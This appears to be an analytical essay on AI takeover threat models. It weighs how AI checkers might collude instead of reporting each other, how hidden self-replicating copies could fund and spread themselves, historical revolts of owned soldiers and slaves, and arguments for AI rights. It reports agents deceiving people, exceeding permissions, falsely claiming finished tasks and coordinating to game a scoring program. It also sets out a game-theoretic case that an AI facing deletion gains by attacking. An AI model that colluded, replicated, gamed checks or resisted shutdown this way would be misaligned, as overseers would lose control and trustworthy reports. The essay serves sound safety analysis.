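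A modest detection rate can be enough if a harmful project involves many steps. Suppose that it takes 20 steps and a checker has a one in three chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance that the checker misses all 20 is:

- (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03 percent.

Karnofsky answers that the AI systems humans turn to for help might side with the population. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the checker does so and lets everything through. The chance that the project succeeds is then:

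- 10 percent + 90 percent × 0.03 percent, or about 10 percent.

Better detection would barely lower that figure, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the checker sides with the population. Adding a second checker with an independent 10 percent chance of doing so would lower it to about 1 percent. But a second copy of the same model would hardly help, because whatever led one copy to side with the population would probably lead the other to do the same. A host should therefore use checkers from different developers, or simpler software that has no aims.

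A conspiracy among AI systems also needs trust. A checker trying to help the population would have to work out which agents belonged to it, and an investigator could pose as one of them. Any signal that lets conspirators recognise each other can also help the host find them.

But copies might not need to communicate to cooperate. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs could gradually learn to manipulate prices without any contact, by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. This makes silent cooperation more plausible, but the programs could adjust to one another over many rounds, while a population trying to take over a data centre would get few chances to practise.

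For now, many hosts do not check carefully. According to 凤凰网, only 24 percent of the British firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe. DIGIT reports that only about half had continuous monitoring. Karnofsky's argument applies more strongly to firms like these than to an AI company that reviews every change.

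### How much a population could use without the host noticing

Hosts count what they own, which makes it hard to misuse a lot of it. Suppose that a company has a million chips and that an hour on each is worth 2 dollars, an illustrative price. Agents that used some of the chips for themselves all year would cost the company:

- about 1.75 million dollars for 100 chips, or 0.01 percent of the total
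- about 175 million dollars for 10,000 chips, or 1 percent
- about 1.75 billion dollars for 100,000 chips, or 10 percent.

A large company might overlook the loss of 100 chips for a long time, but it would be much less likely to overlook the loss of 10,000. Organisations that are short of chips also have a strong reason to find out what each one is doing. According to Harper, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that a lack of computing capacity scared him.

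Karnofsky replies that AI systems might control the information their host relies on, so the host's own records would show nothing wrong. He also thinks a relatively modest amount of secure property might be enough to start with, because the population could use it to earn money and recruit allies.

The first reply is weaker where outsiders keep their own records, as a power company does when it meters electricity. A small start seems more plausible, but the population would then have to grow by buying hardware through allies, who could not easily hide the purchase of a large data centre. The argument therefore depends on whether a small base could become powerful without first becoming large.

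### Copies that work for rival hosts

An AI population spread across many hosts is harder to pause, but its members may work against one another. One instance might negotiate a contract for a buyer while another copy of the same model represents the seller. An instance working for Microsoft could warn the company about a copy misbehaving at Amazon. The Pentagon's platform offers models from Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, so Pentagon staff could ask one company's model to examine another's work.

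Karnofsky thinks this rivalry would not help if AI systems had different aims from humans and were willing to work together. Their combined strength compared with humans would then matter more than which company ran each one. This conclusion follows from his assumption about their aims, but is not evidence for that assumption. If most copies simply do what their hosts ask, copies run by rival hosts will compete with each other.

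Evidence from finance shows that systems with different hosts can still act alike. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen if agents at many institutions responded to similar information. If they all sold at once, they could cause a crash without sharing any aim. The crash would be serious, but it would give the agents no lasting control of anything and would probably lead their hosts to restrict them.

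Evidence on whether copies report each other would be more relevant. A host could give an instance signs that a copy at another company was hiding computing time, then see whether the instance reported it. If instances regularly stayed silent, having many separate hosts would be much less reassuring.

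## Comparing with people who had numbers or position but no rights

A lack of legal standing does not always keep a group weak. People who had been bought as property took over the state in Egypt in 1250 and in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, by 1804. Other groups in a similar legal position failed to take power, or held it for a time and then lost it.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

For about a thousand years, rulers in the Muslim world bought foreign boys, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers. Such a soldier was called a mamluk, Arabic for "one who is owned". A ruler who distrusted his relatives hoped that a foreigner with no family nearby would depend on him alone. The owner usually freed the soldier after training, so Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves* uses the term "military slave" for anyone who came through this system, whether or not he was later freed.

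Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240 to 1249, formed a corps of Turkish mamluks called the Bahriyya. He also promoted his own mamluks to high command and gave them income from estates he had taken from his predecessors' officers. The state kept the land, and the sultan could give the income to somebody else.

He died during a war against French crusaders. His son Turanshah arrived to take over, and the army soon defeated the crusaders and captured their king, Louis IX. Turanshah then began replacing his father's officers with his own friends. One chronicler wrote that Turanshah, when drunk, would slice the tops off candles with his sword and shout that he would do the same to the Bahriyya.

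On 2 May 1250 a mamluk struck Sultan Turanshah with a sword after a banquet, wounded him slightly and ran away. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) recounts that the sultan fled to a wooden tower and begged his army for help. Husam al-Din, a free commander whom the sultan had recently dismissed, had a large cavalry force nearby. Chroniclers disagree about whether he set out too late or never meant to help, but nobody stopped the Bahriyya corps from killing the sultan. According to one chronicle, there were 23 conspirators, some from outside the corps, and El-Merheb suspects a joint coup.

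Turanshah was about to exchange King Louis for a ransom and the port of Damietta, which would have freed him to deal with his father's officers. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) describes how officers plotted against Turanshah's grandfather during an earlier crusade. He bought them off with money and larger land grants, then exiled them a year later, once the crusaders had left. Those officers had been safe only while the sultan needed them for the war, and in 1250 the conspirators struck before the same thing could happen to them.

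The mamluks made al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, sultan. She had been a slave herself. Aybak, a mamluk officer, took command of the army and became sultan within three months, at first alongside a six-year-old prince from the old dynasty. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

The Bahriyya may have been less formidable than this suggests. Lev describes a small corps that lacked cohesion and soon broke up. The story that it won the decisive battle against the French comes from a chronicler who wanted to present the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs. If Lev is right, the coup succeeded largely because nobody else with soldiers was willing to defend Turanshah.

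### The Janissaries

The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry, had firearms, regular pay and barracks in the capital, but in law they remained the sultan's slaves. Officials had taken them as boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them.

In 1621 the Ottoman sultan Osman II failed to capture the fortress of Khotyn, in what is now Ukraine. He blamed the Janissaries and planned to recruit a new army in Anatolia. The Janissaries deposed him in May 1622 and put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and Osman's captors killed him at the age of 17. Janissary revolts later helped remove three more sultans, in 1703, 1730 and 1807. The last of these, Selim III, had built a separate modern army, but it retreated from a confrontation with the Janissaries and their provincial allies the year before he fell.

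The Janissaries never replaced the dynasty. They wanted a sultan who would pay them and leave the corps alone, so they used their power mostly to block changes. By 1826 the corps had about 135,000 men on its rolls, up from fewer than 38,000 in 1609. Many were shopkeepers and craftsmen who drew a soldier's pay.

Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent 18 years preparing to do without the Janissaries. He won over religious leaders and some of the Janissaries' own officers, and built up an artillery corps that would obey him. When the Janissaries rebelled in June 1826 against his plans for new troops, his gunners shelled their barracks. He abolished the Janissary corps, and his government executed thousands of its members.

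### Spartacus and his followers

In 73 BC about 70 gladiators armed with kitchen knives and spits escaped from a training school in Capua, in southern Italy. They were property under Roman law and held no position in the state. Under Spartacus and other leaders, they attracted farm slaves and captured better weapons. Ancient estimates of their numbers reach 120,000, including people who did not fight.

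Rome's best troops were abroad, so it first sent about 3,000 hastily raised militia. The rebels defeated these and several larger forces. But they split twice, and Roman armies destroyed both breakaway groups. According to Plutarch, pirates who had agreed to carry them to Sicily kept the rebels' payment and sailed away without them. In 71 BC the Roman commander Crassus crushed the main force with eight legions and crucified 6,000 prisoners along the road to Rome.

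Even at 120,000, the rebels were a small share of Italy's slaves. They also controlled nothing that Rome needed in order to fight them, so the Senate could raise new legions once it took them seriously.

### The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue had about 556,000 inhabitants in 1789, and roughly nine in ten were slaves. French law classed them as movable property. They grew the sugar that made the colony rich, and some had positions of trust as coachmen or as drivers, who directed other slaves' work. Several leaders of the revolt that began in August 1791 had been coachmen or drivers.

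Their masters were already quarrelling over the French Revolution and over the rights of free people of colour, many of whom owned slaves. In 1793 Spain and Britain went to war with France and invaded the colony. Spain armed some of the rebels, including Toussaint Louverture, who became their best-known general. France's representatives abolished slavery in the colony that year, partly because they were short of soldiers and needed the former slaves to fight. Louverture changed sides in 1794, after Paris extended abolition to all French colonies.

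Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control. It captured Louverture, but his former officers turned on the French when they realised that slavery might return. Yellow fever killed thousands of French soldiers, and a new war with Britain cut off reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804, after about 200,000 of its Black inhabitants had died.

### What separated success from failure

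The table treats the Janissaries' victory in 1622 and their defeat in 1826 as separate cases.

| | Mamluks, 1250 | Janissaries, 1622 | Janissaries, 1826 | Spartacus's followers | Saint-Domingue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Their own | Their own | Their own, but weaker than the sultan's artillery | Improvised, then captured | Improvised, then captured or supplied by Spain and France |
| Command posts | Many | Many | Many, but some officers backed the sultan | None | Few at first, later much of the colonial army |
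| Cohesion | Disputed | Strong enough to act together | Weaker | Two major splits | Rival leaders, who united against France in the end |
| Could the master do without them? | Not while the war lasted | Not yet | Yes | Yes, for fighting | No, for either work or fighting |
| Divisions among the masters | Free commanders let the sultan die | Another sultan was available | Few | Few | Many |
| Outside help | None | None | None | Pirates, who cheated them | Spain, and later Britain's war with France |
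| Result | Took the state | Replaced the sultan | Destroyed | Destroyed | Won independence |

The Janissaries had the same legal status in 1622 as in 1826, so their status cannot explain why they won the first time and lost the second. The main change was that Mahmud had another force ready. Osman had made the mistake of letting the Janissaries learn of his plan before he had another force.

Numbers alone explain little about who won, either. The Bahriyya brought down a dynasty with perhaps a thousand men, while 120,000 rebels in Italy lost, as did the Janissaries with 135,000 men on their rolls. The size of Saint-Domingue's huge enslaved majority probably did matter, because France could not run the plantations or hold the colony without their cooperation.

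All the winners had weapons, and all faced masters who were divided or whose own commanders would not defend them. Outside help was important in Saint-Domingue, but the winners in Cairo and Istanbul did not need it. The Haitian leaders fought one another for years and still won, so perfect unity was not essential. But the table has more conditions than cases, so other explanations would fit it too.

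Institutions already give AI agents positions of trust, which makes the Mamluks and Janissaries closer precedents than Spartacus. But those soldiers needed weapons to do their job, whereas an agent that handles invoices does not. A host can therefore get most of the benefit of AI without giving it weapons, which every successful group had.

### Turning power into rights

The Mamluks went furthest in making their position permanent. They appointed judges and officials, and controlled the purchase and training of the next generation of soldiers. Beaumont (2004) cites the historian Winslow Clifford's view that they limited violence among themselves by sharing resources fairly evenly and rotating power. Their land grants still depended on service, and some of the stigma of having been slaves remained. Lev mentions Aqtay, the Bahriyya's leader, whom a merchant had once sold for 1,000 dinars. Aqtay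 later held the revenues of Alexandria and married into the ruling family of Hama in Syria, which astonished people because he was a mamluk.

Spartacus's followers won no rights. The Janissaries won pay, privileges and places in the corps for their sons, but all of these depended on belonging to the corps. Sultan Mahmud II could therefore end them by abolishing it, even though the Janissaries had held their position for centuries.

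Haiti's former slaves gained both freedom and a state, but other governments were slow to recognise that state. France did so only in 1825, when it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, largely to compensate former slave owners. The United States waited until 1862. Haitians therefore governed their own territory for decades before they had full legal recognition.

### The Mamluks as an "alignment failure"

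A light-hearted essay, *al-Mamluk Takeover*, treats the events of 1250 as a precedent for AI taking power. It compares the mamluks' training to alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. It also compares their fear of Turanshah's purge to an AI system's fear of shutdown, and their later control of recruitment to AI systems that copy and improve themselves. Its main lesson is that "initial alignment is not a guarantee of enduring alignment".

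The comparison is useful, but it oversimplifies the history. The essay credits the mamluks with "perfect initial obedience", but Lev reports that most of al-Salih's mamluks deserted him when he lost Damascus, shortly before he came to power in Egypt. He owed his throne partly to another ruler's mamluks, who had helped depose his brother. He had good reason to doubt that mamluks were reliable, yet he kept buying them. Lev finds this hard to explain. Al-Salih probably trusted the alternatives even less. A company that needs AI agents to keep up with its competitors could likewise choose to rely on them, knowing they might be unreliable.

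The essay also suggests that rapid changes of sultan stopped any family from establishing a dynasty, but the descendants of one mamluk sultan, Qalawun, held the throne for most of a century.

Other writers use slave revolts to make a moral argument. *Enslaved Minds* suggests that intelligent machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. An opinion piece in Salon (2025) lists the Haitian Revolution, American abolitionism and the campaign for women's votes as precedents for recognising AI rights. Haiti fits awkwardly in that list because its people won their freedom mainly by fighting. Neither argument bears on whether an AI population could win such a fight.

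### How far the precedents apply to AI

Four chosen cases cannot show how often groups without rights take power. Famous victories get into history books, and winners can pay chroniclers to record them. Two earlier slave wars against Rome failed, and historians often call the Haitian Revolution the only slave revolt that founded a state.

Even soldiers with positions in the capital could lose a revolt. In 1169 the Black African regiments of Egypt's previous dynasty, many of them slaves by origin, rose against Saladin in Cairo. His Syrian cavalry destroyed them in three days. Others never rebelled. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* quotes a chronicler's account of a ninth-century commander whose troops had fled. He told his slaves and freedmen to save themselves, but they chose to die beside him, saying he had freed them from slavery.

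The Mamluks are also an imperfect test of legal standing, because most had probably been freed before they held high office, and a free man could own property and make contracts. Lev calls even the slave status of such corps an educated deduction, since the sources contain so little about it. The Janissaries and the people of Saint-Domingue are better evidence that a group can gain power while its members are still legally property.

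An AI population is weaker than all four groups for as long as its host really controls the machines, because the host can switch its agents off before accusing them of anything and restart them later. None of the four groups could be stopped this way. Turanshah, for example, could not pause the Bahriyya while he looked into the rumours, and his threats gave them a reason to strike first.

Copying helps both an AI population and its host, but it favours whoever controls the hardware. A regiment that lost 500 men needed years to train replacements, whereas an AI population with spare hardware could replace 500 instances in minutes. The host, however, can also load a different model onto its chips. Mahmud needed 18 years to replace the Janissaries, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

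Being able to inspect agents mostly favours the host. The conspirators of 1250 could talk in private, but a host can read its agents' messages and give a thousand copies the same staged opportunity to rebel. The host loses this advantage if nobody checks the agents or if they can recognise a test.

The greatest uncertainty is whether AI systems would have a motive to revolt. Slaves wanted freedom, and the soldiers wanted to keep their pay and their lives. AI systems might not mind being owned or paused, in which case revolt would be much less likely than it was among people. If they came to want something their hosts refused, these precedents suggest that their lack of rights would do very little to protect the hosts.

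## Estimating how large a population could live without its hosts

If an AI company stops running its agents, some copies might still run elsewhere, and the danger they pose depends largely on how many there can be. Every copy needs a machine and every machine has an owner, so no AI population can live entirely without hosts. But copies might run on machines whose owners want them to continue, or on machines whose owners do not know what is running on them. This section calls the second kind hidden copies.

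### Rogue replication

Researchers were studying this possibility well before AI agents could run for days. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) calls the relevant ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more computing power. It could then run more copies of itself, run them faster or perhaps train better successors. The paper warns that nobody could put a limit on the harm once many copies were out of human control, since even crude schemes can do serious damage at sufficient scale.

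The paper did not treat escape from the developer as necessary, partly because the model might already have access to its own weights. A criminal could also deliberately start such a population.

In 2024, METR developed the idea into a threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) called "rogue replication". By METR's definition, AI systems would have to acquire the resources they need to operate independently of humans, maintain those resources, and avoid shutdown. Acquiring a server is much easier than keeping it for years against the wishes of its owner and the police. A country's government has territory and an army to help it keep what it controls.

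In November 2025 METR applied the threat model to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It relied on the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The model's time horizon on software tasks was about 2 hours 42 minutes. Using deliberately aggressive assumptions, METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

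METR judged that rogue replication was very unlikely at that level. Hidden copies would have to run complicated operations reliably while fraud investigators and police looked for them. Agents tend to do worse in such conditions than on tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

That forecast covered only six months. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the figure was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond the range where METR trusts the test. Only the lower figure is within the 20-hour limit. An employer would want the lower figure, since a task completed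 by cheating is no use to a customer, but a population working against its hosts might find cheating useful.

METR's researchers have since had more trouble measuring the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's reassurance from 2025 should therefore carry little weight at the end of 2026.

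### Testing the parts of replication

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute released in 2025, divides replication into four abilities:

- getting hold of the model's own weights
- setting up working copies on other machines
- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping the copies running and out of human control.

The institute tested seven leading models on 65 tasks in 20 groups, using sealed-off computers and mostly simulated banks and cloud companies. Each model had ten attempts at a task and passed if it succeeded once. By that standard, the best model had a better than even chance of passing in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

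Allowing ten attempts makes the test much easier to pass. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 50 percent when p is only about 7 percent. A model could therefore pass while failing about 93 percent of its attempts, and a real bank or cloud company might become suspicious long before the tenth.

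The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server or sending cryptocurrency. They never passed a simulated bank's identity check and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. AISI expected the identity-check results to improve as image generation improved. It also found that some models reported completing tasks they had not started, or refused to continue after identifying the test as a simulation, so the scores may understate what those models could do.

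AISI concludes from the tests that a model that cannot do every part of replication probably cannot replicate by itself, but that a model that can do each part separately might still fail at the whole. Keeping copies running is especially hard to judge from a short test. If a hidden copy has a 99 percent chance of getting through each day undiscovered, its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 percent.

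Models have improved quickly since then. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, says the improvement was only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously. In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI models could copy themselves between machines in a laboratory test on deliberately weak systems. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the most powerful models needed too much computing to spread this way.

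### Hiding on the host's own chips

METR's more recent work focuses on AI companies' own computers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

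According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were much better at programming than at stealth or at predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

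These findings are from the spring of 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies also had some influence over what METR could publish. They could withhold information or leave the exercise without public notice. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

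The main headings in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* are alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. Rogue replication no longer has its own heading. METR still cares whether agents could get away with serious harm, but it now studies this mostly inside AI companies, where agents already have chips, weights and electricity and do not have to earn money to pay for them.

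In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments coordinated without permission, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Agents spent several days looking for ways to make a scoring program accept cheated answers, and the incident included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can organise without permission, but not that they can support themselves, because they were trying to pass a test and OpenAI was paying for the computing power they used.

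Hosted groups could become much larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told American senators that companies that automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times the size of this one (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent.

### What 10,000 chips would cost

Suppose an AI population wants 10,000 H100-equivalents of its own, and that renting each costs 2 to 3 dollars an hour. Then:

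- 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours in a year × 2 dollars = about 175 million dollars a year
- 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours in a year × 3 dollars = about 263 million dollars a year

The hourly price is an assumption, and prices change with demand and contract length. At 4 dollars an hour, the bill would be about 350 million dollars.

Converting chips into copies requires another assumption. Karnofsky supposed that one copy with human-level abilities needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a chip running AI models usually achieves only part of its maximum. If it achieves 30 percent:

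- 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3 copies per chip

So 10,000 chips could run about 30,000 copies at roughly human speed. If the copies worked ten times as fast, as Amodei imagines, the same chips could run only about 3,000.

The table applies these assumptions to other sizes and compares them with the world's stock of AI computing power, which was roughly 16 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025.

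| H100-equivalents | Rent per year | Copies | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 to 2.63 million dollars | 300 | 0.0006% |
| 10,000 | 175 to 263 million dollars | 30,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 1.75 to 2.63 billion dollars | 300,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI's use in December 2025) | 30 to 46 billion dollars | 5.2 million | 11% |
| 16.7 million | 292 to 438 billion dollars | 50 million | 104% |

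On these assumptions, Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would have needed slightly more than all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, even at ordinary human speed. No hidden population could be nearly that large. A single large developer could run several million copies, but only if it stopped serving customers and training new models.

A population of 30,000 could still be dangerous. It would be three times the size of the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, though the comparison holds only if those agents needed no more computing than the copies assumed here. A group as large as the one in the July incident would need only about 400 chips, costing $7 million to $10.5 million a year.

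The computing power each copy needs is less certain than the rents. Karnofsky's figure was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, 10,000 chips would run 3,000 copies instead of 30,000.

For most governments, 175 to 263 million dollars a year is not a large sum. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and its government spends more than 10 billion dollars a year, so renting 10,000 chips would take less than 3 percent of its budget. Tuvalu, whose human population is about a third as large as this population of copies, could not afford the rent, which would be more than twice what its economy produces in a year. But even Tuvalu can tax its residents and receive foreign aid openly, while a hidden population has to earn or steal the money.

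### Earning the rent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent might support itself. The agent has to earn enough to pay for its computing, storage and transaction fees. Once it has saved more than the cost of setting up another copy, it can pay for one, and the new copy starts earning too.

At three copies per chip, each copy costs about 5,800 to 8,800 dollars a year to run. A copy that could do a skilled person's work would easily earn that if customers paid it a skilled person's wage. With Cotra's running cost, it would have to earn 58,000 to 88,000 dollars a year, leaving much less for growth.

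But customers would have little reason to pay those wages, because they could buy the same work from an AI company. If many companies offer copies of similar models, competition should push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them. Hidden copies would have the same running costs and would also have to pay intermediaries and replace lost servers, so they would struggle to profit from honest work. They might do better at crime, where AI companies don't compete with them, but crime gives victims and police a reason to look for them.

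A hidden population would also start small. With $300,000, about as much as it could plausibly keep in hidden accounts today, it could rent 11 to 17 chips for a year and run 34 to 51 copies. If it began with 50 copies and doubled every six months, it would need just over nine doublings, or more than four and a half years, to reach 30,000. By then AI companies would probably have replaced their models several times, and customers would have little use for the old model's work unless the population had improved itself.

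Growth also has to outrun losses. Suppose that hosts discover and stop some of the copies each month, and the remaining copies then increase their number by 10 percent:

- If hosts stop 5 percent a month, the population is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 each month, and grows by about 70 percent in a year.
- If hosts stop 15 percent a month, it is multiplied by 0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935 each month, and loses more than half its members in a year.

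Hosts can therefore make a hidden population shrink by finding copies faster than the population can replace them, even if they never find every copy. This is much easier than eliminating the population, which may be very hard. Police forces have fought online criminal groups for decades without getting rid of them, and a hidden AI population could start again from a single surviving copy of its weights.

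### Size against independence

A large population needs hosts who supply chips in bulk, and those hosts can pause it. Copies that avoid such hosts are harder to pause, but they have to pay for their own computing and stay few enough to escape attention. The sizes below are rough estimates from the arithmetic above.

| Where the copies run | Likely size | What limits it | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
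| On a large AI company's servers, with its approval | Up to millions | The company's chips | The company, within minutes |
| On machines whose owners do not know | Dozens to thousands | Money, and how much the owners overlook | Each owner, after finding out |
| On machines that private allies rent or buy | Hundreds to tens of thousands | The allies' money | The allies at any time, or the police with legal grounds |
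| In a friendly state's data centres | Hundreds of thousands, if the state has 100,000 chips | The state's chips and electricity | The state, or foreign powers by force or economic pressure |

Hidden copies also have trouble working together. OpenAI's mathematical agents could exchange findings freely on one company's network, but hidden copies on scattered machines would risk exposing one another if they did the same. They could reduce this risk by communicating less, but thirty thousand copies that cannot pool their work would lose much of the benefit of being a large population and would resemble a collection of small gangs more than a small country.

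The estimates for hidden copies assume that hosts will stop any copies they discover, but some hosts might choose to keep running them. If the owners of only 1 percent of the world's AI chips did so, the population would have 160,000 chips and could run 480,000 copies, 16 times as many as on 10,000 rented chips. A security adviser should therefore worry more about hosts who would refuse to stop than about servers that nobody has found.

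### Cheaper copies

If each copy needed a tenth as much computing power, the same 10,000 chips could run 300,000 copies. Older AI abilities have seen this kind of reduction, since developers regularly find ways to get similar results from smaller models. These copies would also run on more kinds of computer, including some in homes and small offices, which would make them harder to find.

But the hosts could also run more copies on each chip, so a company with 1.74 million chips could still run 174 times as many copies as a hidden population with 10,000. Whether the change helps the hidden population depends on what it is trying to do. If it is competing with AI companies for customers, or trying to outthink the agents looking for it, its relative size matters and it gains little. If it is trying to do something that takes a fixed amount of work, such as planning a fraud or developing a weapon,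 the absolute number of copies matters, and the additional copies are a real danger even if the hosts have many more.

The hosts could use their larger numbers for defence, but defence is often harder than attack because defenders have to protect every hospital and power company, while an attacker may need to find only one weakness.

### Open weights

Open weights remove the first obstacle that RepliBench tests, since an AI population would not have to obtain its weights from a company guarding them. Open weights also make a shutdown harder to complete, because even if every data centre deleted the model, somebody could restart it from a copy on a disk at home.

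Open weights would not provide any chips, though. At the prices assumed above, an open-weight population of 30,000 costs as much to run as a closed one of the same size. Open weights therefore improve a population's chance of surviving somewhere far more than its chance of becoming large.

They could also increase the number of willing hosts. Since the developer cannot recall the model, a government trying to stop the population would have to persuade or compel each machine's owner separately. An owner who found the model profitable or doubted the warnings about it could keep running it at no extra cost.

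### A friendly government as host

A government that wanted the population to continue could remove several limits by paying the rent from taxes, protecting the buildings with its army and refusing foreign requests for a pause. The copies could then work openly and communicate as much as they liked. They would also benefit from the protection that international law gives to a state's territory, although that protection would belong to the state. Government support is the most realistic way for an AI population to get the kind of secure base that Karnofsky describes.

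The number of copies would still depend on the host's chips. Renting 100,000 chips would cost 1.75 to 2.63 billion dollars a year, which a rich small state could afford. But the state could not safely rent them abroad, because the foreign owner could switch them off. It would have to buy the chips, power them at home and replace them as they wore out. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a country without its own chip industry would still depend on foreign suppliers. A trade embargo, however, would take years to have its full effect on machines already running.

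A friendly government could also pause the population whenever it chose. It would probably want something in return for its chips, such as weapons research or help against its opponents, and it could switch to a different model if the copies refused. The government's army would make the population very hard for the rest of the world to stop, but the population would depend on that one government. The copies would become independent of the government only if it came to need them too much to pause them, or if they gained control of the weapons that protected them.

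## Deciding whether AI systems should have property and rights

An AI population depends on its hosts partly because the law doesn't let it own anything, and legislators could change that. Some American states have instead banned AI personhood, but a Delaware committee has proposed a form of company that an AI agent would manage. People who want rights for AI on safety grounds worry about AI systems that have nothing to lose, while their opponents worry more about AI systems that have their own money and servers. Both dangers could be real, so legislators have to consider whether a law can reduce one without greatly increasing the other.

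### Why both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most detailed case for rights. It considers AI systems that are about as capable as humans and have goals that partly conflict with their owners' goals. An owner has a reason to replace such a system even if it has done nothing wrong, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 80 percent is worth much more than one with an overlap of 40 percent. The law lets the owner delete or retrain the system, and the police would help if it resisted. The system therefore has a reason to stop humans before they can delete or retrain it.

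Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that prevents humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's first and the humans' second:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
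| **AI ignores humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by ignoring each other, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does not help if it already expects humans to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

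Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out the option of pausing an AI. They assume that humans who disabled an AI only temporarily should expect it to retaliate, so each side aims for a permanent victory. This assumption is doubtful for instances on a host's servers, because a paused instance can't retaliate and the host can restart it if the suspicion that led to the pause proves wrong. The game fits better when copies are also running somewhere the host can't reach.

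### Why a ban on deletion might not be enough

The simplest reform would forbid humans to delete an AI but let them keep using its work. Suppose a one-sided human attack then gives the AI 1,500 instead of 0, and humans 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000). Humans still prefer exploiting the AI (3,500) to ignoring it (3,000). The result is peaceful, though the AI gets much less than humans do.

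But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no ban on deletion could produce peace. The law would have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000, and there would be only 3,999 to divide.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Humans give something up by protecting the AI, so they would be tempted to withdraw the protection later. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack early, while they could still win.

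### How contracts turn the game into trade

Contracts help because both parties can gain from them. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so a sensible seller would not deliver them. If the seller can sue, both do better by keeping the bargain. The seller ends up with the payment of 3, and the buyer ends up with goods worth 3 more than the price.

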